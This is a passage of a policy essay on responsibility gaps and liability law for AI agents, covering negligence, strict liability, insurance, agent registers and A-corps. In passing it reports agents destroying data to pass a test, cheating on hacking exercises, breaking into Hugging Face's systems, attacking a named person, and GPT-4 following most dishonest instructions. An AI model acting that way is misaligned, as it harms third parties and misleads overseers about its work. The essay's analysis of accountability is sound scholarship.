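Perhaps nobody is to blame for what the careful company's agent did. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a similar argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if the tolerated rate of failure is as low as technology allows and the risk to each individual is as small as possible. Peter Königs (2022) went further and challenged those who worry about responsibility gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they would be bad. He found the usual answers unconvincing.

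Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable. They object that Simpson and Müller assume we can set reasonable standards of care for AI, as we do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. They also don't want engineers alone to settle the acceptable failure rate. The first objection is stronger for open mandates, because nobody can set a tolerable failure rate for a task the agent hasn't thought of yet, whereas an engineer knows what a bridge is for and roughly what it will carry.

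Danaher worries about what people do when nobody deserves punishment. Victims and the public will still want to punish someone, and he calls the lack of a proper target a *retribution gap*. They may settle for a scapegoat, probably whoever was nearest to the machine. Their wish to punish is a reason to protect the people nearby, since it is not evidence that any of them did wrong.

### Four gaps

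Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think much of this debate is confused because people use "responsibility" to mean several things. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be absent even when the others are present.

Suppose a city gives an agent an open mandate to reduce errors in its housing benefit payments. The agent decides to suspend payments to anyone who has moved twice in a year, so 300 families can't pay their rent. If no one intended this or could reasonably have expected it, there is a gap in *culpability*, which is what Matthias and Sparrow had in mind.

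A mother asks her caseworker why the money stopped, and the caseworker doesn't know. The mother wants the reasons that people normally give one another, without accusing the caseworker of anything. The caseworker's inability to give them is a gap in *moral accountability*. When the elected council asks the same question, the city's managers can't answer because the contractor that built the agent treats its workings as a trade secret. That is a gap in *public accountability*, as Bovens defined it. This kind of gap has also occurred without an agent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors in several American states who couldn't or wouldn't explain mistakes in welfare software.

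The fourth kind, *active responsibility*, is the duty to prevent future harm, which people may lack the awareness, ability or motivation to fulfil. The contractor's engineers assumed that the city was monitoring which tasks the agent took up, and the city assumed that the engineers were. Self-set tasks widen this gap more than the others, since few people feel responsible for preventing harm from a task that nobody assigned. It is also the easiest gap to close, because the city can decide beforehand who will monitor the agent's choice of tasks.

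Closing one gap may leave the others open. Good records would let the caseworker explain the suspensions but wouldn't make anybody culpable. Firing the caseworker might satisfy the wish to punish without explaining what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control, which they think could help with all four gaps.

Matthias doesn't separate blame from legal liability, which makes his responsibility gap look more alarming than it is, because an insurer can pay the families' late fees even if nobody did anything wrong. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that people expect when a service fails. The city can restore the payments, compensate the families, and change the system to prevent a repeat. Only the fourth remedy, a sanction, normally requires someone who deserves it.

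### People who leave the task vague

The discussion so far has assumed that the people giving instructions are honest, but some may leave a task vague because they hope the AI system will do something they'd rather not ask for.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game that offers small rewards for lying. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three ways of instructing a simple program to report for them.

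| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | about 95% |
| Told the program exactly what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study of 801 people made delegation optional. About half of them delegated, and the results among those people were very similar.

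The researchers counted any dial setting other than full accuracy as cheating, which may slightly overstate how common dishonesty was, since someone who moved the dial one notch may not have thought of that as lying. But the pattern held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers actually reported, and according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of those using the dial cheated to the fullest extent.

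People mostly instruct today's agents in ordinary language, and the effect was much smaller with such instructions. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die game, about 25% asked for cheating by their own account, roughly the same as among those who had to spell out exact rules. They didn't ask machines to cheat noticeably more often than they asked humans. But human agents followed only 42% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though the researchers paid them to comply, while GPT-4 followed 93%. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, humans followed 26% and GPT-4 followed 61%. Companies have since replaced these models, so the exact rates are out of date. Still, a human employee may refuse a dishonest task, and that check is weaker with a machine that usually complies.

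Someone who turns the dial to "maximize profit" can say she never told the program to lie. This is a poor excuse, because lying was the only way to earn more than 35 cents. Setting a goal that can't be reached honestly is close to asking for dishonesty, at least when the person setting it knows this. The instruction "Improve the product as you see fit" is different. An agent can improve a product in many decent ways, so a company that gives this instruction hasn't asked for lies about a competitor.

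By the same test, OpenAI may be partly to blame. An agent could solve some of OpenAI's hacking exercises only by cheating. OpenAI had no reason to want this, because cheating makes the results worthless. But whoever rewards success at a task that can't be done honestly helps to produce the cheating, and how far OpenAI is to blame depends on what it knew about the exercises.

The experiments measured what people asked for, not how often a machine departs from an honest request. They also can't show why a particular company gives vague instructions. Many companies give open mandates because they don't know which improvements they need. Someone who uses vagueness to avoid knowing is more to blame, and Köbis and colleagues sensibly advise against interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance afterwards.

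### Can an arrangement make accountability impossible?

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen and colleagues make a stronger claim than Matthias. They argue that in some arrangements of people, institutions and technology, nobody can be held accountable "regardless of effort". They compare answering for a system to being a company director. Knowing a lot about business doesn't make someone a director, because an institution has to create the position and appoint them. If no available person or organisation can fill the role of answering for an AI system, nobody can be held accountable for it.

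The 20 conditions they looked for in OpenClaw come from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with people who work on AI. The conditions include a chain of suppliers too long to trace, a system too fast to supervise, and a nominally responsible person who has no power to intervene. Two came only from the interviews. Some interviewees asserted that nobody can punish an AI system, without giving a legal or philosophical reason. The interviews also showed, in 20 passages, that practitioners often didn't know about the standards that were supposed to apply to them, so writing more standards may achieve less than telling people about the existing ones.

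The word "impossible" is too strong for the argument, since a new law or a redesigned product can change the arrangement. Nguyen and colleagues place their conditions on a scale by how hard they are to fix. Existing measures can fix some, such as unclear roles inside a company. Most would need new rules or different incentives. Accountability is impossible under any arrangement only at the far end, because an AI system can't experience punishment or remorse. That may be true, but it only rules out holding the machine itself accountable. A computer science professor they interviewed observed that when a dog bites you, you sue the owner.

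Some of their evidence from OpenClaw shows that nobody tried to hold anyone accountable, not that nobody could have succeeded. They count legal accountability as missing partly because no one took or considered legal action over the attack on Scott Shambaugh. They also rely on OpenClaw's open-source licence, which disclaims liability, but Shambaugh wasn't using OpenClaw and hadn't agreed to its terms. They acknowledge that they may have found 17 of the 20 conditions partly because they chose an unusually autonomous system.

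For over a week, the agent was the only visible party, so people could direct praise or blame only at it. It went by the human-sounding name MJ Rathbun and had accounts on several sites, and Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took its side. But an operator who is hard to find may still be to blame, whereas the careful company did nothing wrong even though everyone knows where to find it.

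In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, written after the summer's incidents, Burgess (2026) accepts that it may be impossible to trace an agent's decision to any particular human, but still gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility. These positions are compatible because an owner can be responsible for harm they didn't choose, as when a dog bites someone. Similarly, where no one can be accountable in the full sense, Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people liable regardless of fault or restricting the use of such systems.

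## Which changes to the law would help, and at what cost?

Suppose the bakery's customer, whose allergy note the careful company's agent destroyed, has $500,000 in hospital bills and lost earnings. Under negligence law the company would probably owe her nothing, because it took every sensible precaution. Many reformers want to change that, and five questions help to compare their proposals:

- Does the victim get compensation?
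- Does the rule put pressure on whoever can prevent the harm?
- Does it work when the defendant can't pay?
- How much useful activity does it discourage?
- Does a court have to decide whether the agent set its own task?

The last question matters because if money depends on whether an act was a chosen step or a departure, people will argue about it for years.

### Modest changes

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Maarten Herbosch (2025) argues for adjusting existing law. He thinks legal scholars exaggerate how unusual AI is. He applies an economic standard, under which a good rule leads everyone involved to take the precautions that are worth their cost.

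One of Herbosch's adjustments would extend the "loss of chance" doctrine, which courts have used mainly in medical malpractice, to AI generally. Under this doctrine, a claimant can recover in proportion to the chance that the defendant took away. That would help the nine families in the patient-monitor example, who could all lose in court although the update caused four of the nine missed emergencies. If each family lost $900,000, each would receive four-ninths of that, or $400,000. The manufacturer would pay $3.6 million in total, which equals the harm the update did. Five families would get money they weren't owed and four would get too little, but nobody can tell which are which.

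Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training as a manufacturing defect. American courts apply strict liability to those defects, so the bakery's customer wouldn't have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. She would still have to prove that the training was inadequate, and an agent that destroys data to pass a test may have had exactly the training its developer planned. The parties would probably argue about what counts as adequate training instead of about design. Herbosch would also let a court treat using no AI at all as an alternative design where a person could have done the job.

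These changes are modest in method, but their effect would be larger, because Herbosch wants developers to be strictly liable for most harm. He makes exceptions for harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice, and for systems whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for them, such as self-driving cars that make the roads safer for everyone. For those systems, he would spread the cost more widely, perhaps through compulsory insurance.

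The exception for informed deployers creates a problem when a company gives an agent an open mandate. The company knows less about what could go wrong than it would with a fixed task, so on Herbosch's reasoning it would bear less of the responsibility and the developer would bear more. This rewards companies for giving vague instructions. A court could avoid this by considering whether the company knew how much freedom it was giving the agent, since companies nearly always know that.

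Herbosch's proposals cost little and mostly apply in the same way whether a human or the system set the task. They don't help a victim whose defendant can't pay. Herbosch limits his argument to systems that perform specific, targeted tasks, and accepts that unpredictability might be a better objection for more general systems.

### Strict liability

If the careful company were strictly liable, it would owe the customer her $500,000. It would also have a reason to think harder about how much freedom to give its agent.

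Suppose an open mandate earns the company $30,000 a year more than a fixed task would. Even if the company takes every sensible precaution, the mandate carries a 1% chance each year of causing other people a $5 million loss, which is an expected loss of $50,000 a year. Under negligence law, the company keeps the $30,000 and other people bear the expected loss. A court could find that giving the mandate was itself negligent, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor, explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that under current American law, not deploying an AI system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the company would go back to the fixed task, because the mandate would cost it $20,000 a year more than it earned. If the mandate earned $80,000 a year more than the fixed task, the company would keep the mandate and pay for any damage.

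The best argument for strict liability when an agent sets its own tasks is that courts don't have to decide how wide its mandate should have been or whether it departed from that mandate.

The disadvantage is that companies will give up some useful activity. If the open mandate also saved the shops $40,000 a year that the company couldn't charge for, the total benefit would be $70,000 against an expected loss of $50,000. The company would still drop the mandate, because it would collect only $30,000 of the benefit and pay for all of the harm.

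#### Dangerous activities

Weil thinks American courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. The category covers only uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm.

AI agents are hard to classify as abnormally dangerous in law because the activity must be uncommon and the harm physical. Driving kills far more people than blasting, but it doesn't qualify because so many people do it, and office agents are becoming common too. Running more than a thousand hacking agents at once is still uncommon, but the break-in at Hugging Face did no known physical harm. A legislature would therefore have to write a new rule, which Weil also suggests.

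#### Animals

Animal law fits agents better in one respect, because animals also do things that nobody told them to do. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger or another dangerous species is strictly liable for the harm it does. The keeper of a dog or a horse is strictly liable mainly if the keeper knew about a dangerous characteristic that such animals don't normally have, or have only in particular circumstances. Many American states make owners pay for a dog's first bite, so a court there doesn't need to find out whether the dog was guarding the yard as its owner wanted or acting on its own.

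In England and many American states, owners of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land are strictly liable for the damage. Straying cattle are a closer analogy than a dog bite for an AI agent that gets into another company's servers.

The comparison with dogs is weaker when many owners run copies of the same agent. If 10,000 businesses run copies and one copy destroys a customer database, it is unclear whether the law should treat the other 9,999 like owners of a dog known to bite. Because the copies share a model, one copy's behavior is better evidence about the others than one Labrador's bite is about other Labradors. But adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software made attacks far rarer in OpenAI's later tests, so copies in different settings may behave very differently.

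Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, the Harvard researchers who discussed New York's chatbot, base a whole scheme on medieval English animal law. As Harvard Magazine describes it, they sort AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can be held accountable for them:

| | An owner is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian": a city's advice chatbot | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
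| Higher risk | "Pit bull": a system that prioritises emergency patients | "Wolf": a network of agents that earn money and create further agents |

Owners would be responsible for Pomeranians and pit bulls, and pit bulls would face closer regulation. Society would mostly tolerate foxes, and governments would keep wolves away from anything dangerous.

The magazine presents the Hugging Face incident as one version of the wolf scenario. That seems wrong, because OpenAI built and ran the agents, so they were pit bulls that had escaped. If escaping could turn a pit bull into a wolf, an owner would benefit from losing control of it. The Animals Act sensibly treats the last keeper as the keeper until somebody else becomes one. A similar rule for AI would be particularly useful if an agent copied itself onto strangers' computers.

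An agent's risk also depends on what it can access. A maintenance agent is much less dangerous when it works on a copy of the customer database than when it works on the live one, so a regulator can't judge an agent's risk by its model alone.

### Punitive damages for harm too large to pay for

Strict liability gives a company little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over. Weil proposes that courts charge the company for that risk earlier, when they hear a case about a smaller, related incident.

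Suppose a test of hacking agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a break-in that does $2 million of damage. That is an expected loss of $2,000. The same test has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100,000. Leaving aside whatever the company could pay before going bankrupt, ordinary damages make it care about the $2,000 but not the $100,000. To correct this, a court could add punitive damages whenever the smaller break-in happens:

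$100,000 ÷ (1/1,000) = $100 million.

The company would then expect to pay $102,000 per test on average, which matches the full risk.

The sum depends on an unknown probability. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million, the punitive damages should be $1 billion, but if it is 1 in 100 million, they should be $10 million. Opposing experts could defend either figure. Existing law is also a serious obstacle. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that no court has based them on harm that might have happened but didn't. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 50 times the compensation.

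A company might also learn to prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore allow these damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. Precautions in hacking tests probably do, since better isolation prevents both.

Weil wants liability to be the "central pillar of AI governance", according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), but he acknowledges its limits. If a catastrophe is unlikely to be preceded by smaller warnings, courts have no earlier case in which to award damages for that risk. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that liability can't sensibly make a developer pay for harm caused when its progress leads competitors to rush.

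His proposal puts pressure on the right companies and doesn't require a court to decide whether the task was self-set. But its main purpose is deterrence. It would give the victims of the small incident a windfall and still leave the victims of the catastrophe with nobody able to pay them.

### Compulsory insurance

In 1927 Massachusetts became the first American state to require drivers to carry liability insurance, and every other state except New Hampshire followed. The requirement helps victims of drivers who have no money, and it gives insurers a financial reason to discourage bad driving. Weil would require developers of advanced AI to carry more insurance the more dangerous their systems could be, and a developer couldn't train or release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it.

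Many insurers, however, are now seeking to exclude AI-related damage from their policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for exclusions. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover just because the claimant's lawyer mentioned AI. Insurers may not use every exclusion they file for. AIG, for example, has said that it has no current plans to apply its own.

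Insurers have good reason to be nervous, because AI losses may all arrive together. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of an agent causing a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 130, so it can charge each business $13,000 and be fairly safe. If the businesses all use the same model, and one flaw makes every copy fail at once, the insurer may pay nothing for 99 years and $10 billion in the hundredth. The average is still $100 million a year, but a year's premiums at $13,000 each would cover only $130 million of the $10 billion.

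Insurers also can't see how their customers use AI. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgages, but that tool has a fixed task, and Munich Re evaluated it itself. A company that gives its agent an open mandate couldn't tell Munich Re what the agent will be doing next month. In July, the firm that writes many of the industry's standard policies said it was considering new exclusions for AI agents.

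Existing insurance cover is small. Specialist policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. If a legislature required much more cover than insurers will sell, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban.

Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think these worries are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. It wants the government to start by collecting reports of AI incidents, so that insurers have loss data to calculate from.

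#### The nuclear model

In the 1950s, private insurers wouldn't cover nuclear power stations on terms the operators could afford. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now divides the cost of an accident into layers. The operator's own insurance pays first, up to about $500 million. If that isn't enough, the operators of all the country's roughly 100 reactors must contribute, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The operators aren't liable for anything beyond that, and Congress has promised to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

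The second layer gives every operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants. If AI developers had to pay for one another's disasters, OpenAI's competitors would take more interest in how well OpenAI isolates its tests.

A report by insurers and researchers, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, sketches an AI version of the nuclear insurance model, with about $500 million of private cover and a shared pool in the low tens of billions. With a $20 billion pool, a $50 billion disaster would leave $29.5 billion to taxpayers or victims. The arrangement suits a handful of large developers, much as it suits reactor operators, but it doesn't suit the thousands of businesses that deploy agents, because nobody could assess them all. *Government Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence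 Technologies* extends the nuclear model to areas such as health care and self-driving vehicles, where losses are more varied but usually much smaller.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) goes further and proposes making the government the insurer. Developers would have to pay a fee based on their risk. To set it, the government would survey experts, including some who work for the developers. Answers would score higher if they turned out to be more common than the group predicted, a method that rewards honesty. The method is clever, but it can't supply knowledge that none of the experts have. Because developers would pay before anything goes wrong, the scheme at least doesn't depend on a small incident happening first, as Weil's does.

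An insurance scheme doesn't need to distinguish self-set tasks from other tasks unless the policy makes that distinction. A policy that covered only an agent's "authorised" acts would make it necessary again to determine who set the task, and would leave the victim without cover when she most needed it.

### Registering agents

Insurance can't help someone who doesn't know whose agent harmed her. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection, and none of the agents that still exist accepts responsibility. They say the law first needs "thin" identification, which ties each agent's actions to a human, and compare it to the rules that require banks to check their customers'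 identities.

The Harvard researchers suggest digital "dog tags" recording an agent's owner, permissions and capabilities. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a register that links every agent to an identified person or company. They point out that existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not whether that permission was valid or who is legally responsible for the agent. They also argue that strict liability without a register would discourage the use of agents, because companies would have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They are promoting their own design. Their argument is also stronger for agents from several companies working together than for one company's agent working in its own database.

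A tag identifying each agent's operator might have helped Hugging Face learn sooner whose agents had attacked it. The company announced the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI reported that its agents were responsible. A tag would have helped Scott Shambaugh more, because he still doesn't know who ran the agent that attacked him. But an operator who wants to stay anonymous won't register voluntarily, so websites would have to turn away unregistered agents, and some sites would turn away hobbyists and researchers as well.

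Registration doesn't compensate anyone by itself, but it makes other rules easier to use. It gives victims someone to sue, and a record of the agent's permissions would help courts and auditors recognise when the agent departed from them. The Harvard researchers suggest a compensation fund for victims of agents that nobody can trace. Britain has had something similar for road accidents since 1946. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by motor insurers, compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers.

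### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Warner's bill would create a federal register for one kind of agent. The bill is mostly about competition and consumer protection, though he introduced it on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted its agents' role in the attack. It builds on a scheme that Warner first proposed in 2019, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026).

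The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would let people choose an agent to shop, post or manage accounts for them on any platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The platform would have to admit the agent on fair terms. The agent's provider, including anyone who runs an agent only for themselves, would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

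The agent would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It couldn't benefit itself at the user's expense or pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. No contract could waive these duties. If a user asked for running shoes and the agent bought a gym membership, it would probably breach these duties, and nobody would need to decide whether the purchase was a step in the task or a departure from it. The "reasonable expectations" standard is workable for shopping but helps less when the user has told the agent to do whatever it thinks best.

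The draft places these duties on the agent, even though an agent can't pay a fine. The provider has to take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply, and is answerable for a "pattern or practice" of violations, which may not include a single disastrous purchase. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also notes that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation, and gives the example of a request for "a good hotel in New York" that leads to a far more expensive booking than the user expected. The FTC could impose penalties for each user affected, which puts pressure on providers but doesn't guarantee the user a refund.

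The bill wouldn't have done much for Shambaugh either. It protects an agent's own user, and registration is required only to use the special interface that platforms would have to build. It doesn't deal with agents that control an ordinary browser as though they were the user.

### Should an agent be a legal person?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. It also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register. More than 150 experts objected to the idea of electronic persons in an open letter the following year, partly because they thought it would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The Commission never proposed it, and by 2020 the Parliament itself was saying that AI systems have no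 legal personality.

Making an AI agent a legal person doesn't give it any money. Herbosch points out that lawmakers would also have to define what the agent can legally do, give it property and appoint a human to represent it. Once they have found someone to provide the money, it may be simpler to make that person liable.

Arbel and colleagues have a more developed proposal, the "A-corp", a company that people own but AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. The owner gives an AI manager a digital certificate, and the manager can pass limited permissions to other agents. The company isn't bound by a contract or payment that lacks the certificate.

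The A-corp is meant to influence the agents as well as identify the owner. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal. If the A-corp holds these and a court can seize them, the agents in charge have a reason to obey the law and to keep control away from agents with other aims. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money and disappear.

That might work for contracts, which need a signature, but it works less well for harm, because an agent can break into a server without a certificate. The prediction about incentives is also uncertain, because agents don't always protect what they have. Some of OpenAI's agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. And badly run A-corps will hurt people while the market is removing them.

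The more familiar objection is that companies shield their owners. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi ran over a pedestrian. The alleged owner had divided his taxis among ten companies, with two taxis and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance each. The state's highest court refused to let the claim against him personally proceed as written. A developer could divide its agents among a thousand A-corps in the same way. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but that standard is close to negligence, so the careful company's customer could recover only what was in the A-corp's account. Requiring A-corps to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance would protect her better.

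The main advantage of the A-corp is that it would be accountable for whatever its agents did, regardless of who chose the task. Weinstock suggests a similar corporate status for agents that nobody can trace to a human, but such agents would be hard to bring to court and may have no assets to pay damages.

Some American states have rejected AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law also denies personhood to animals and "environmental elements", and Utah's 2024 law does the same for plants and the weather. These laws may not rule out A-corps, since the legal person would be a company and the AI would only manage it. Delaware's rule that company directors must be human is a more immediate obstacle.

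### Contracts that shift the loss

While legislators debate these ideas, suppliers are dividing the risk through their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other model developers offer comparable terms. The big suppliers protect customers against copyright claims, but not against claims for injury, discrimination or harm that an agent causes by acting on its own.

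Suppose the software company pays $30,000 a year for the model behind its maintenance agent, and a court orders it to pay the bakery's customer $500,000. The company can recover at most $30,000 from the developer and has to cover the other $470,000. If its insurance excludes AI, the company may go bankrupt, and the customer may not get her money.

Developers have a reasonable defence, because they don't know whether a customer will use a model to write birthday cards or manage allergy records, and because the software company decided what its agent could access. But only the developer can retrain the model, and a cap of $30,000 gives it little reason to. Large customers often accept terms from AI suppliers that they would refuse from anyone else, because there are few developers to buy from.

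These terms don't bind the customer in hospital. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a manufacturer can't use a contract to reduce what it owes an injured person. The AI LEAD Act has a section on "unconscionable liability limitations", according to Congress.wiki.

Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also protects businesses. A supplier can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and any cap on its liability for other losses from negligence has to be reasonable. A British company that accepted a contract under Californian law may not get this protection. A court judging whether a cap is reasonable under the Act considers what the supplier could afford and how far it could have insured itself.
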